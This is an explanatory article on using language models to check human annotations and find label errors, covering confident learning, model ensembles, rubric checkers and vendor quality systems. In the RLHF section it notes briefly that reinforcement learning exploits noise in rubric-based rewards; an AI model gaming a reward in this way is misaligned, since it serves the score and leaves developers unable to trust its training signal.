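# Language-model-assisted review of human annotations

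## Where a model checks human training data

Companies that build language models pay people to produce some of their training and test data. These people label examples, rank a chatbot's answers, write their own answers, correct bad ones and draw up scoring guides. Each such contribution is called an annotation, and the person who makes it is called an annotator, or a trainer if they rate or correct a chatbot's answers. Annotators misread instructions, get tired and sometimes cheat, so someone has to check their work. Other people used to do this checking, but language models increasingly do part of it. A model that does this is called a checker, whether it produces a score, a verdict, a written comment or a decision about which person should review the annotation next.

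A single item can call for labels, a ranking and free text at once. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected data on when AI agents (models that act for a user, for instance by sending an email) give away private details. Annotators read a short scenario and two messages that an agent might send. They marked whether each message leaked something sensitive and whether it left out something the task needed, then picked the message they preferred and explained why. In total, 599 people produced 3,516 of these annotations.

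Other annotation work requires a professional. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on real office work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people with an average of 14 years' experience write both a work request and the finished product. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Scoring guides, or rubrics, are a newer kind of expert annotation. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report that experts at the data company Surge AI write 10 to 40 criteria for one prompt, so that a model can grade any response point by point. Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave) as tasks for its own workers, in a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces.

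Human ratings influence the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Trainers compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot by trial and error towards responses that the reward model scores highly. As Tamber and colleagues point out, the reward model by then uses only its learned parameters and has no access to the original annotations. Nobody can find a careless ranking in those parameters and delete it. Rubrics affect the chatbot more directly, since a model's verdicts on the criteria serve as the reward, but Mehta and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning efficiently finds and exploits any noise in the reward.

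Checking has also become harder. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and trainers miss more of them.

### The older checks

The oldest way to check annotators is to include questions with known answers. In *MultiProSE* (2025), a project to label Arabic texts for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, 15 candidates first took a test of 100 texts and had to score above 70% on both sentiment and emotion. The team then mixed 100 texts with known answers into every round of annotation and discarded annotations that scored below 70%. The team acknowledges that this took extra effort and lengthened the project. Someone must also settle the answers beforehand, which is feasible for sentiment labels but nearly impossible for a seven-hour piece of professional work. An annotator can also pass while getting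 a quarter of the known answers wrong.

Another approach is to ask several people the same thing. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common sense about how long events last, researchers collected five human answers per item and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Whenever a batch fell short of 0.6, they discarded everything from the worker with the lowest estimated competence and tried again, and they ended at an average of 0.68. Five answers cost five times as much as one, and dropping people until the rest agree doesn't guarantee that the rest are right, because a misreading shared by most of the group will remain. Projects that keep the disagreements have to settle them, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) lists the usual ways: majority vote, a third annotator, an expert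 who decides, or a discussion.

Agreement statistics have a quirk that matters later for checkers too. The most common one, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the privacy data, pairs of annotators agreed on leaks 78.4% of the time and on omissions 75.8% of the time, which looks like much the same performance. Yet kappa was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. The reason is that annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything. Two people who each tick "omits" at random 16.5% of the time already agree on about 72% of items (0.165² + 0.835²), so 75.8% is barely an improvement on chance, and the formula gives roughly 0.12. Tamber and colleagues accordingly put the low figure down mostly to how rare omissions are. Whatever its value, kappa describes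 a whole set of annotations. It can't point to the bad one.

Checking annotations by hand requires a second human reviewer, which is expensive, so most projects check only a sample. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, project leads re-evaluated a random 15% of finished items, often 20% or 30%, and sent the annotators corrections with short explanations. They did not recheck most of the data.

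Errors can remain in human annotations even after several people have reviewed every item. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for testing models, chosen from 1,699 candidates, and three software engineers independently reviewed every problem in it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a second review of 138 of the problems, with at least six engineers on each, which found material faults in 59.4%. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model kept failing them, so the rate for the whole set must be lower, but about 82 faulty problems is still 16% of the 500. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a smaller recheck, which used the output of GPT-4.1 mini to review 100 annotations of research papers that human reviewers had already approved. The researchers judged 26% of the annotations wrong, mostly because people had overlooked fine detail.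 That figure is less certain, since the recheck relied on a model and the researchers saw similar misclassifications from their automatic metrics.

### Developers' own accounts

Language models look like obvious candidates for checking fine detail at high volume, and the large developers do use them for it. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "leveraging the model itself to assist in these processes" as a key focus for quality control. The processes are supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reward modelling and reinforcement learning, which make up nearly all training after the initial stage on bulk text. That statement is broad and includes no figures, but OpenAI has been more specific. It announced in 2024 that it had begun work on bringing models like CriticGPT, which writes critiques of ChatGPT's code, into its RLHF labelling, and in 2025 that its models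 had screened all 1,320 tasks in GDPval. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described "the growing utility of agents for scalable data quality checks".

Companies that supply annotators also use models to check the annotators' work, and they advertise doing so. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that judge each annotation against the project's rules. Toloka's *LLM QA* argues that human review alone can't keep up with the volume that frontier developers want.

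### Three places to put a checker

In the privacy project, for example, an annotator has compared the two messages and is about to submit her labels, preference and explanation.

A model can check an annotator's work while she is still doing it. In this project, she first commits to her answers, and the interface then shows her a comparison written by a model. The model is given the two messages, lists the pieces of information in each, and notes which appear in only one. It does not judge whether anything is private. She alone decides whether to revise her answers. Tamber and colleagues chose this order so that the comparison could help her catch an oversight without anchoring her first judgment.

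Rubric writers at Surge AI check their criteria against a model's verdicts. A writer drafts a criterion, grades a reference response by hand, and gives both to a model to grade as pass or fail. If the model's verdict differs from the writer's, the writer looks for an ambiguity in the wording and rewrites it. As an adversarial test, the writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks whether the model's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the model failed a poem for the words "his heart". The writer narrowed the criterion to poetic alliteration and added a definition, after which the model gave correct verdicts for both passing and failing responses. A second expert still reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disputes.

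A model can next check the work after the annotator submits it and before a human reviewer sees it. Tamber and colleagues used a model, Qwen3.6-27B, to score how specific each written explanation was and flag the poor ones. A flag marks an annotation that may be wrong, careless or not the annotator's own work. A single flag had no consequences for the annotator. The team added up the flags for each person, manually reviewed the people with high rates, and removed those whose work was poor, along with everything they had submitted.

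In GDPval, OpenAI's models reviewed whole expert tasks. They checked whether each task fitted the stated occupation, whether it was mainly computer work, whether files were missing, and whether it was too simple, such as a task that takes five minutes. The experts received the feedback as suggestions because, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, models make mistakes. The models could not alter a task, and each task got at least three human reviews and five on average.

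A third project, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), used a model only to select responses for further human review. Google's open model Gemma3-27B rated curated responses on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and team leads took another look at those with low ratings. The ratings did not measure whether a response followed the ethical framework that the dataset was meant to teach, so a clear and helpful response that violated the framework could presumably get a high rating and miss the extra review. Each team also had its own review.

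Finally, a model can check data that has already been accepted. OpenAI did this with SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its 731 public tasks come from the history of software projects rather than from paid annotators, but the procedure would also work on annotators' data. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks for two further reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and ran tests, and a researcher read their summaries and decided whether the task was broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing any of the machine analysis. The researcher and agents judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. At this stage, whoever owns or relies on the data acts on the findings, and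 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Reviewing an annotation or replacing it

All of these checkers leave a human annotation in place until a person decides otherwise, but a project can easily drift from that practice. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts with the features of each car marked up, had a model redo all 5,440 verification records and compared the results with the work of 44 annotator accounts. A rule fixed in advance flagged an account only if it agreed poorly with both the model and its human peers. No account met the rule, because too few people had worked on the same records. *Auto-Features* then removed two accounts because they agreed poorly with the model alone, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 between pairs of humans. People later read all 30 affected records and confirmed that these annotators had misunderstood the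 task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

Up to this point the model was a useful checker, but the team then filled the 30 gaps with the model's own labels. For those records the model is the annotator, and no human annotation remains to review. Agreement between humans and the model across the collection rose from 0.687 to 0.693, but removing the people who disagreed with the model most would have raised it anyway.

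Thirty records out of 5,440 hardly matter, but other projects give the whole labelling job to a model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies models that control robots. Four people labelled 100 samples of the robots' written reasoning, and Google's Gemini agreed with their majority on 87–95% of examples, depending on the question. Gemini then labelled the entire dataset. Here the humans were checking the model. This may be a sensible way to get labels, but its success isn't evidence that a model can find mistakes in human labels. The question to ask of any system is whose label ends up in the data when the human and the model disagree and no person steps in.

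### Counting hits and false alarms

Whether a checker is any good comes down to a few counts. Suppose a company has 1,000 annotations, 100 of them wrong, and runs a checker over the lot (the numbers are invented):

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Annotation is right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

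Consider a set of 1,000 annotations, 100 of which are wrong, and a model that flags 170 annotations, 80 of them real errors. The base rate is the share of annotations that are wrong before any checking, here 10%. Recall is the share of real errors that the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, 80 of 170, or 47%. A human reviewer who reads only the flagged items reads 170 instead of 1,000, spends a bit over half of that time on correct annotations, and never sees 20 of the errors.

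Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors, so a figure from a messy dataset doesn't carry over to a careful one. If the same checker reviews a cleaner batch of 1,000 annotations with only 20 errors, it still flags 80% of the errors (16) and wrongly flags 10% of the good annotations (98). Precision drops to 16 in 114, or 14%, and a reviewer finds about six false alarms for every real error.

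Recall is harder to measure than precision. In OpenAI's audit, the filter's precision was about 87% according to the engineers (249 of 286 flagged tasks) and 70% according to the researcher working with the agents. Its recall is unknown because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The word "wrong" in the table is also harder to apply to some annotations than to others. Whether a car feature is mislabelled is a matter of fact, but a ranking of two professional documents may have no correct answer. When expert graders in GDPval compared the same pieces of work, spending more than an hour on each comparison, they agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A checker that contradicts one of these experts may have found an error, or may only have reached a judgment that another expert would share.

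## Finding wrong labels in finished datasets

One way to find errors in an existing set of labels is to have a model label the same items again. A program compares the model's labels with the human labels and ranks the items where they differ by the probability the model assigned to its own answer. People then re-examine these items, starting with the highest probability, until their time or budget runs out. Researchers already used this method before language models could follow instructions, with small models they trained on the dataset itself.

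### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a rule that uses a dataset's labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how many of the labels are wrong. The classifier must not be trained on the items it predicts, because it could memorise their wrong labels. So one trains it on part of the dataset, has it predict the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out until every item has a prediction.

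The rule then sets how high a probability has to be before it counts as evidence. For each class j, the threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives to j on the items that people labelled j:

t_j = (1 / n_j) × Σ p(j; x), summed over the n_j items x with the label j

An item with some other label i counts as a likely j if p(j; x) is at least t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, the item is counted under the most probable of them.

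Suppose a classifier gives pictures labelled "leopard" an average leopard probability of 0.9, and pictures labelled "jaguar" an average jaguar probability of 0.7 (the numbers are invented). A picture labelled "leopard" with a jaguar probability of 0.75 counts as a mislabelled jaguar, because 0.75 is above the jaguar average. A picture labelled "jaguar" with a leopard probability of 0.8 doesn't count as an error, even though leopard is its most probable class, because 0.8 is below the leopard average. Without separate thresholds, the method would keep flagging pictures as mislabelled members of whichever class the classifier is overconfident about.

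Counting all items this way gives a table with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true label. Once each row is scaled to match the number of items with that label, the estimated error rate, ρ, is the share of items off the diagonal. The calculation assumes that the risk of a mistake depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a leopard can be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every picture of a leopard has the same risk. This is a simplification, since blurred pictures are easier to mislabel.

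Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the rule to the test sets of 10 widely used datasets of images, text and sound. In a set of n items, they flagged the ρ × n items with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged item (or at a sample, in the two largest datasets) and said whether it showed the given label, the predicted label, both or neither. The given label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

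On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Precision ranged from 15 of 100 flags in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a set of sound clips. Low precision is expected in MNIST because only 0.15% of its test labels are wrong, but error rates don't fully explain the variation, since AudioSet's is only 1.35%. Some false alarms were correct labels on unusual pictures, such as a close crop of an old sewing machine or an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit.

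Northcutt and colleagues estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the 10 test sets. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the items that the method passed. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the set. They agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of these errors. For another 597, most workers thought that both labels fitted the picture.

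Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of image models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the two datasets where the team tested this. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. ResNet-50 would fall behind the smaller ResNet-18 if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by just 6%.

### Language models as second annotators

A language model can check labels with only a prompt, whereas confident learning needs a classifier that has learned the task from the dataset. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used this approach to recheck four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark of factual consistency. Each item pairs a source text with a generated text and is labeled 1 if the generated text is consistent with the source and 0 if it isn't.

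The team gave each item to four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), with four prompts for each model, and asked for a single character, 0 or 1. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so the team took the probabilities of "0" and "1", rescaled them to add up to 1, and averaged them over all models and prompts. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. Its label was the answer with the higher average probability, and its confidence was that average. Larger ensembles found errors more accurately than small ones, and their results varied less.

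In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labelled the generated text inconsistent with the source. The ensemble gave a 98% probability that it was consistent, and human experts agreed that it was consistent.

The experts were two of the researchers. They relabelled every disputed item in shuffled order, with neither the original label nor the ensemble's in view, and then discussed the items on which they differed. For 160 items from each dataset, this was the result (the last column divides the third by the second):

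| Dataset | Ensemble disagrees with label | Label is wrong | Share of disagreements that are label errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Overall, slightly under half of the disagreements were errors in the original labels, so a project that always adopted the ensemble's answer would have introduced more errors than it fixed. But when the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors. A reviewer who checks only those labels will miss the errors at lower confidence. The experts disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the disputed items before discussing them, so which labels counted as wrong depended partly on that discussion.

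Crowd workers would have been a poor substitute. Nahum and colleagues had three minimally screened crowd workers label 100 items from each dataset, and the workers' agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07). Better-trained workers would presumably do better but would also cost more.

Correcting the test labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%, a relative gain of 14%. (The paper's headline figure of "up to 15%" is also a relative gain.) DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the team had trained on the uncorrected labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine, possibly because it had learned the annotators' mistakes along with the task.

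Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the design of the study, though. The experts re-examined only the items on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label, so every correction changed a label to the ensemble's answer, and GPT-4 was part of the ensemble. Errors that the models shared with the annotators stayed in the test set. GPT-4o wasn't in the ensemble and gained nearly as much, which suggests that the effect isn't only an artefact, although GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4.

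For training data, the team tried handling suspect labels without expert review. Where the ensemble confidently predicted a different label, they either dropped the original or flipped it to the prediction, then trained a small model on the result. The model's performance improved by up to 4%, and flipping worked better than dropping at high confidence. Dropping or flipping randomly chosen labels didn't help. Flipping helped here because the datasets had so many errors. In a cleaner dataset, more of the flips would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

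### Wrong formulas in FOLIO and MALLS

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, examined two datasets for translating English into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "every", "some" and "if". Each label is a whole formula, which is much more complicated than a 0 or 1. They checked 275 entries from FOLIO, made up of 73 stories of about six sentences each and 202 single-sentence conclusions, and the first 100 entries of the MALLS test set. GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, and the dataset's creators described the test set as human-checked, so any errors there got past human reviewers.

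Two reviewers with training in logic read every entry without seeing the output of the models the team later tested. They found wrong formulas in 117 FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 MALLS entries (42%). One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its formula reverses the condition and means that every relaxing vacation includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. Some FOLIO formulas had unmatched brackets or misspelt symbols, but three-quarters of the faulty ones were well formed and had the wrong meaning.

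The FOLIO figure is high partly because the reviewers counted a story as wrong if any of its sentences was wrong. By the paper's estimate, about 18% of individual sentences are wrong, assuming each faulty entry contains one bad sentence. FOLIO also records whether each conclusion is true, false or unknown given the story, which allows a mechanical check. An automated theorem prover using the original formulas gave a different answer from the recorded one 18% of the time. Most of those conflicts came from bad formulas, but the reviewers also corrected 17 of the recorded answers.

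These errors had a large effect on measured accuracy. The benchmark counts a model's formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference, so a right translation fails whenever the reference is wrong. With the corrected references, Google's Gemma 4 rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO, and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 47.5% to 58.5%. Across the three models and both datasets, scores rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The corrected references may not account for the whole gain, because in the second test the models also received a corrected list of the symbols they were allowed to use, which could have made the task easier.

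After people had done all of this auditing, Brunello and colleagues could measure how much of the work a language model would have saved. They gave a model each sentence, its formula and the list of symbols, and asked it to answer "yes" if the formula was right, "no" if it was wrong, or "?" for ambiguous or uncertain cases. After a "no" or a "?", the model also had to write a better formula, which went into the dataset immediately. A reviewer would then read the entries in order of risk, starting with unreadable outputs, then "?", "no" and "yes".

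The comparison is with reading in random order. FOLIO starts with 57.5% of its entries right, so after a reviewer has corrected a share h of the dataset,

accuracy = 0.575 + 0.425 × h

which reaches 90% at h = 0.765. In other words, one has to read about 76% of FOLIO, and nearly the same share of MALLS. With Gemma 4's verdicts and rewrites, it took about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS.

Most of the saving on MALLS must have come from Gemma's own rewrites, not from directing the reviewer to the right entries. With 42 of 100 formulas wrong at the start, a reviewer who reads five entries can raise accuracy to 63% at most. On FOLIO, reading 20% of the entries could raise accuracy to 77.5% at most, so the rewrites must account for the rest of the improvement there too. The figures therefore combine the effects of reviewing human labels and replacing them, and a project that wants a person to approve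 every change would save much less.

The rewrites also aren't very reliable. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the formula in place after a "no" was right only about half the time, and after a "?" it was right 28% of the time. The "yes" verdicts were much more reliable. With Gemma, they covered about half of each dataset, and more than 97% of those formulas were correct. On FOLIO, that means only about four of the 117 wrong formulas received a "yes", a count that is known only because people had audited every entry.

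Rewriting introduced errors into correct data, making up to 5% of the formulas wrong in a set of 213 student formulas that an automatic grader had already verified. The choice of model also made a large difference, since GPT-4o mini's best setup still required reading 46% of FOLIO to reach 90%. Prompts that told Gemma to presume an error, or to answer "?" whenever in doubt, did worse than neutral ones. All the effort figures assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake, but the two real reviewers at first disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas.

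OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also used an automated search to produce a shortlist, which people then reviewed, even though a programming benchmark has tests instead of formulas and no single label for a model to predict.

### When more than one label is right

A model's label can differ from an annotator's without either being wrong. The reviewers of MALLS found that 51% of its sentences have several defensible translations. One of their examples, "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds", may or may not rule out an animal that is both. A benchmark with only one reference formula for such a sentence marks the other reading as an error.

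Rating scales have the same problem. On SummEval, a dataset of summaries that people scored from 1 to 5, Nahum and colleagues ignored one-point differences between the model and the annotator, because counting them would have flagged more than half the dataset.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to separate mistakes from legitimate differences in labelling. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which later analysed the same data, notes that reasons people write while labelling capture their actual thinking rather than a justification made up afterwards.

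At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 anonymized pairs of label and reason, including their own. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepted their own reason. According to the first sentence of one item, newspaper inserts can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents; according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not $5, but later rejected that reason. The label therefore counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

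Under this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per item, so a checker that allows only one right answer per item would often be wrong on this dataset. Other datasets will have less variation, because earlier annotators had already disagreed on these items.

The team then had several methods rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors in each method's top 100. Random order would put about 15 there. Datamaps, which tracks the probability that a small model gives each label during training, put 24 there. GPT-4, which rated how well each written reason supported its label, put 46 there, and a ranking by the other annotators' judgments put 47. The comparison with Datamaps favours GPT-4 somewhat, because Datamaps had no access to the written reasons. Over the whole list, the human judgments were clearly better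 than GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4's top 100 contained only 36% of all the errors.

The other 54 labels in GPT-4's top 100 were valid, and at least 43 of them came from items with more than one valid label. A project that deleted all 100 would discard those 54 valid labels along with 46 errors. Counting how many annotators chose each label helps to protect readings that several people share. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by that count and used Datamaps only to break ties, the ranking beat every individual method, including the human judgments.

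Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, tried to make the model less likely to reject acceptable labels. On tasks such as naming the emotions in a message, a model's first choice is a poor guide to which other answers are acceptable. Their method, label-in-a-haystack, puts the item and its human label in the prompt, followed by other labelled examples, and then asks the model to label the same item. The model only has to copy the label it was given. If that label is plausible but not the model's first choice, its presence in the prompt should be enough for the model to output it. The copying should fail only when the model gives the label a very low probability, and the model's output then serves as a suggested correction.

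The team tested this on datasets of emotions, moral judgments and reclaimed slurs. On the first emotion dataset, larger models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B reproduced the original labels, when given them in the prompt, much more often than they would have predicted them unaided. When the team swapped in random labels, these models rarely reproduced them, and their outputs were closer to the original labels than to the random ones. Smaller models tended to copy whichever label they were given. The team reports that small models trained on the corrected labels performed better.

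Random labels are an easy test, however, because artificial errors tend to be easier to spot than real ones, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues point out about earlier research. The method also tolerates only labels the model treats as plausible, so the model can still fail to copy a label that reflects an unusual but sincere reading.

In some tasks the human labels are so unreliable that when a model disagrees with one, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had models and people mark the exact stretch of text that contains a problem and name its type. In one task the texts were weather reports, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. The human annotators were crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test.

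The researchers judged 216 model annotations, without knowing which model had made each one, and found 49.5% correct. Those correct annotations overlapped little with the human ones (24% by length, or 51% ignoring the type of problem), so the researchers judged 108 human annotations in the same way and found 45.3% correct. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model sample included a harder task, propaganda detection, and only one researcher judged each annotation. Still, treating the crowd workers' answers as the standard would have meant counting many correct model annotations as mistakes. Another 17 of the 108 human annotations were wrong only in type, which a reviewer can fix without redoing the rest.

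## Checking expert answers as they are submitted

A model can't check a chemist's full written solution, or a long conversation written to a client's specification, by redoing the work and comparing the two versions, because two good versions may have almost no sentences in common. Checkers for this kind of work either test the submission against written criteria or solve the problem from scratch and compare final answers. The second method requires an answer definite enough to match, as in mathematics or physics.

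Most published figures for either method come from companies that sell annotation. They tested their own systems, mostly on their own data, and they profit from good results. Researchers outside these companies tested both methods in 2026, but on other systems.

### Testing a submission against written criteria

The simplest check is a single prompt. SuperAnnotate's *From Self-QA to LLMs* gives a template in which a model reads a text and a rubric and returns a pass or fail, its reasons and a list of fixes. The model has to apply every criterion in one reply.

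Toloka's LLM QA gives each criterion to a separate agent. The agent receives the task, the project's guidelines and the part of the submission it has to judge, and returns one verdict. Toloka argues that an agent judging several qualities at once merges them into an average that nobody can act on. The agents can also use tools to open web pages, view images, process audio and video, and run code. If a criterion says that a link must lead to the product the annotator described, the agent opens the link to check.

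The possible verdicts are pass, fail and "unable to verify". The agent uses the third when it meets a technical obstacle, such as a web page that returns an error, or when the guidelines leave room for interpretation. Without this option it would have to guess, and its guesses would look the same in the records as considered verdicts. Many "unable to verify" verdicts at the start of a project suggest that the instructions are unclear, and Toloka advises customers to fix them before paying for more annotation. It recommends settling the quality criteria before writing guidelines to fit them.

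Toloka tested the system on just over 300 real submissions from more than 20 projects, ranging from image annotation to reasoning problems by PhD-level experts. Toloka deliberately favoured hard cases, including ambiguous instructions and borderline work on which human reviewers typically disagree. Its own senior quality reviewers set the reference verdicts.

| Verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
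| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 87.3% | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| Fail | 89.1% | 75.6% | 79.5% |

About a quarter of the fail verdicts were false alarms, and the system missed about a fifth of the submissions that the reviewers had failed. Toloka accepts the false alarms because it considers a wrong pass worse than sending good work to a human reviewer.

Elsewhere on its site, Toloka advertises "89.1% accuracy catching failures", which sounds as if the system catches 89% of them. But accuracy also counts all the good submissions that the system correctly didn't fail. The published figures are enough to work out how many real failures the test contained. For each real failure, the system missed 0.205 on average and raised 0.257 false alarms (0.795 / 0.756 − 0.795). If F is the share of submissions that should have failed, then

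F × (0.205 + 0.257) = 1 − 0.891

so F is about 24%. A checker that never failed anything would have had 76% accuracy by this measure without catching a single failure. In 300 submissions, the figures correspond to about 71 real failures, of which the system caught 56 and missed 15, with 18 false alarms.

The same calculation for the pass verdicts shows that about 72% of the submissions should have passed. That leaves only around 5% for "unable to verify", surprisingly little for a test set chosen partly for its ambiguous instructions. Because other reviewers might have judged many of these cases differently, the recall figure partly measures how well the agents have learned the company's standards. Precision could be quite different on routine work, where failures are rarer.

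Scale AI described a similar system, Archie, in June 2026. Its agents check each annotation against the project's rules, using anything from one model call to a longer investigation with web search and other tools. The company tunes the agents' prompts by what it calls auto-hillclimbing. Hill-climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating. Archie scores a prompt by running it on a calibration set of ideal examples. The prompt may come to fit the quirks of those examples, so a fair test requires examples that were not used in tuning.

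Before deployment, Archie has to match expert human reviewers on pre-delivery checks, but Scale AI doesn't report Archie's precision or recall. The company does report that customers accept 97% of its data on the first pass. That figure reflects the company's whole process, including human review and separate detectors for model-written text and suspicious behaviour, and it also depends on how closely customers check the data.

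*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for a system at Uber AI Solutions, a data-labelling unit of Uber. A language model splits the client's guidelines into single-condition rules, which the system sorts into three groups. Ordinary code checks formatting rules, such as a limit of 20 to 150 words per message. A small model checks simple rules, such as whether the first message includes a greeting. A larger model checks subjective rules, such as professional tone, and writes a short rationale before its verdict.

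To test the system, the team had models write conversations that followed 20 rules and then break exactly one rule in each. These deliberate errors, called seeded errors, make recall easy to measure because the team knows what the checker should find.

| Type of rule | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting | 100% | 100% |
| Simple | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| Subjective | 40.2% | 87.6% |

For subjective rules, three in five flags were false alarms. People can reasonably differ on what counts as a professional tone, and the reference verdicts on these rules came from another language model, so some of the false alarms may be cases where the two models gave different verdicts. Real annotators can also break several rules at once. Still, the drop in precision from 91% to 40% is large enough that Malreddy and colleagues show flags to annotators only as suggestions they can dismiss.

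In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent tested whether models can judge single criteria. They collected 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with either a research report or the full record of an AI agent's work on a programming task. Two groups of people labelled every case independently, and the team then settled their disagreements. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where the criterion is met and their accuracy on cases where it isn't.

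Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best model on research reports, with a score of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best on programming records, with 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human labels scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the records, so the leading models of early 2026 were about as reliable as a trained person. However, the test was easier than ordinary annotation work in one respect, because Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Toloka's third verdict is meant for those criteria.

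The models mostly erred in two ways. They accepted evidence that met only part of a criterion, or they applied requirements that weren't in the criterion, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 was strict on programming records, often treating optional steps as required, but lenient on research reports. Three leading models mostly made errors on different cases. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on programming, so a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from the same model also helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, because voting can't remove an error that a model makes every time.

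The two studies also tested whether each criterion needs its own call, and the answer seems to depend on the material. On the programming records, every model that Peng and colleagues tried did worse when it judged four or five criteria in one call, often by more than 10 points. On the reports, which were about a seventh as long, combining criteria made little difference. In the Uber system, the larger model did slightly better on subjective rules when it checked all 20 rules together, perhaps because a judgment about tone depends on context that a single rule leaves out. But that took 37 seconds instead of 2.3, which is too slow for feedback while someone is writing.

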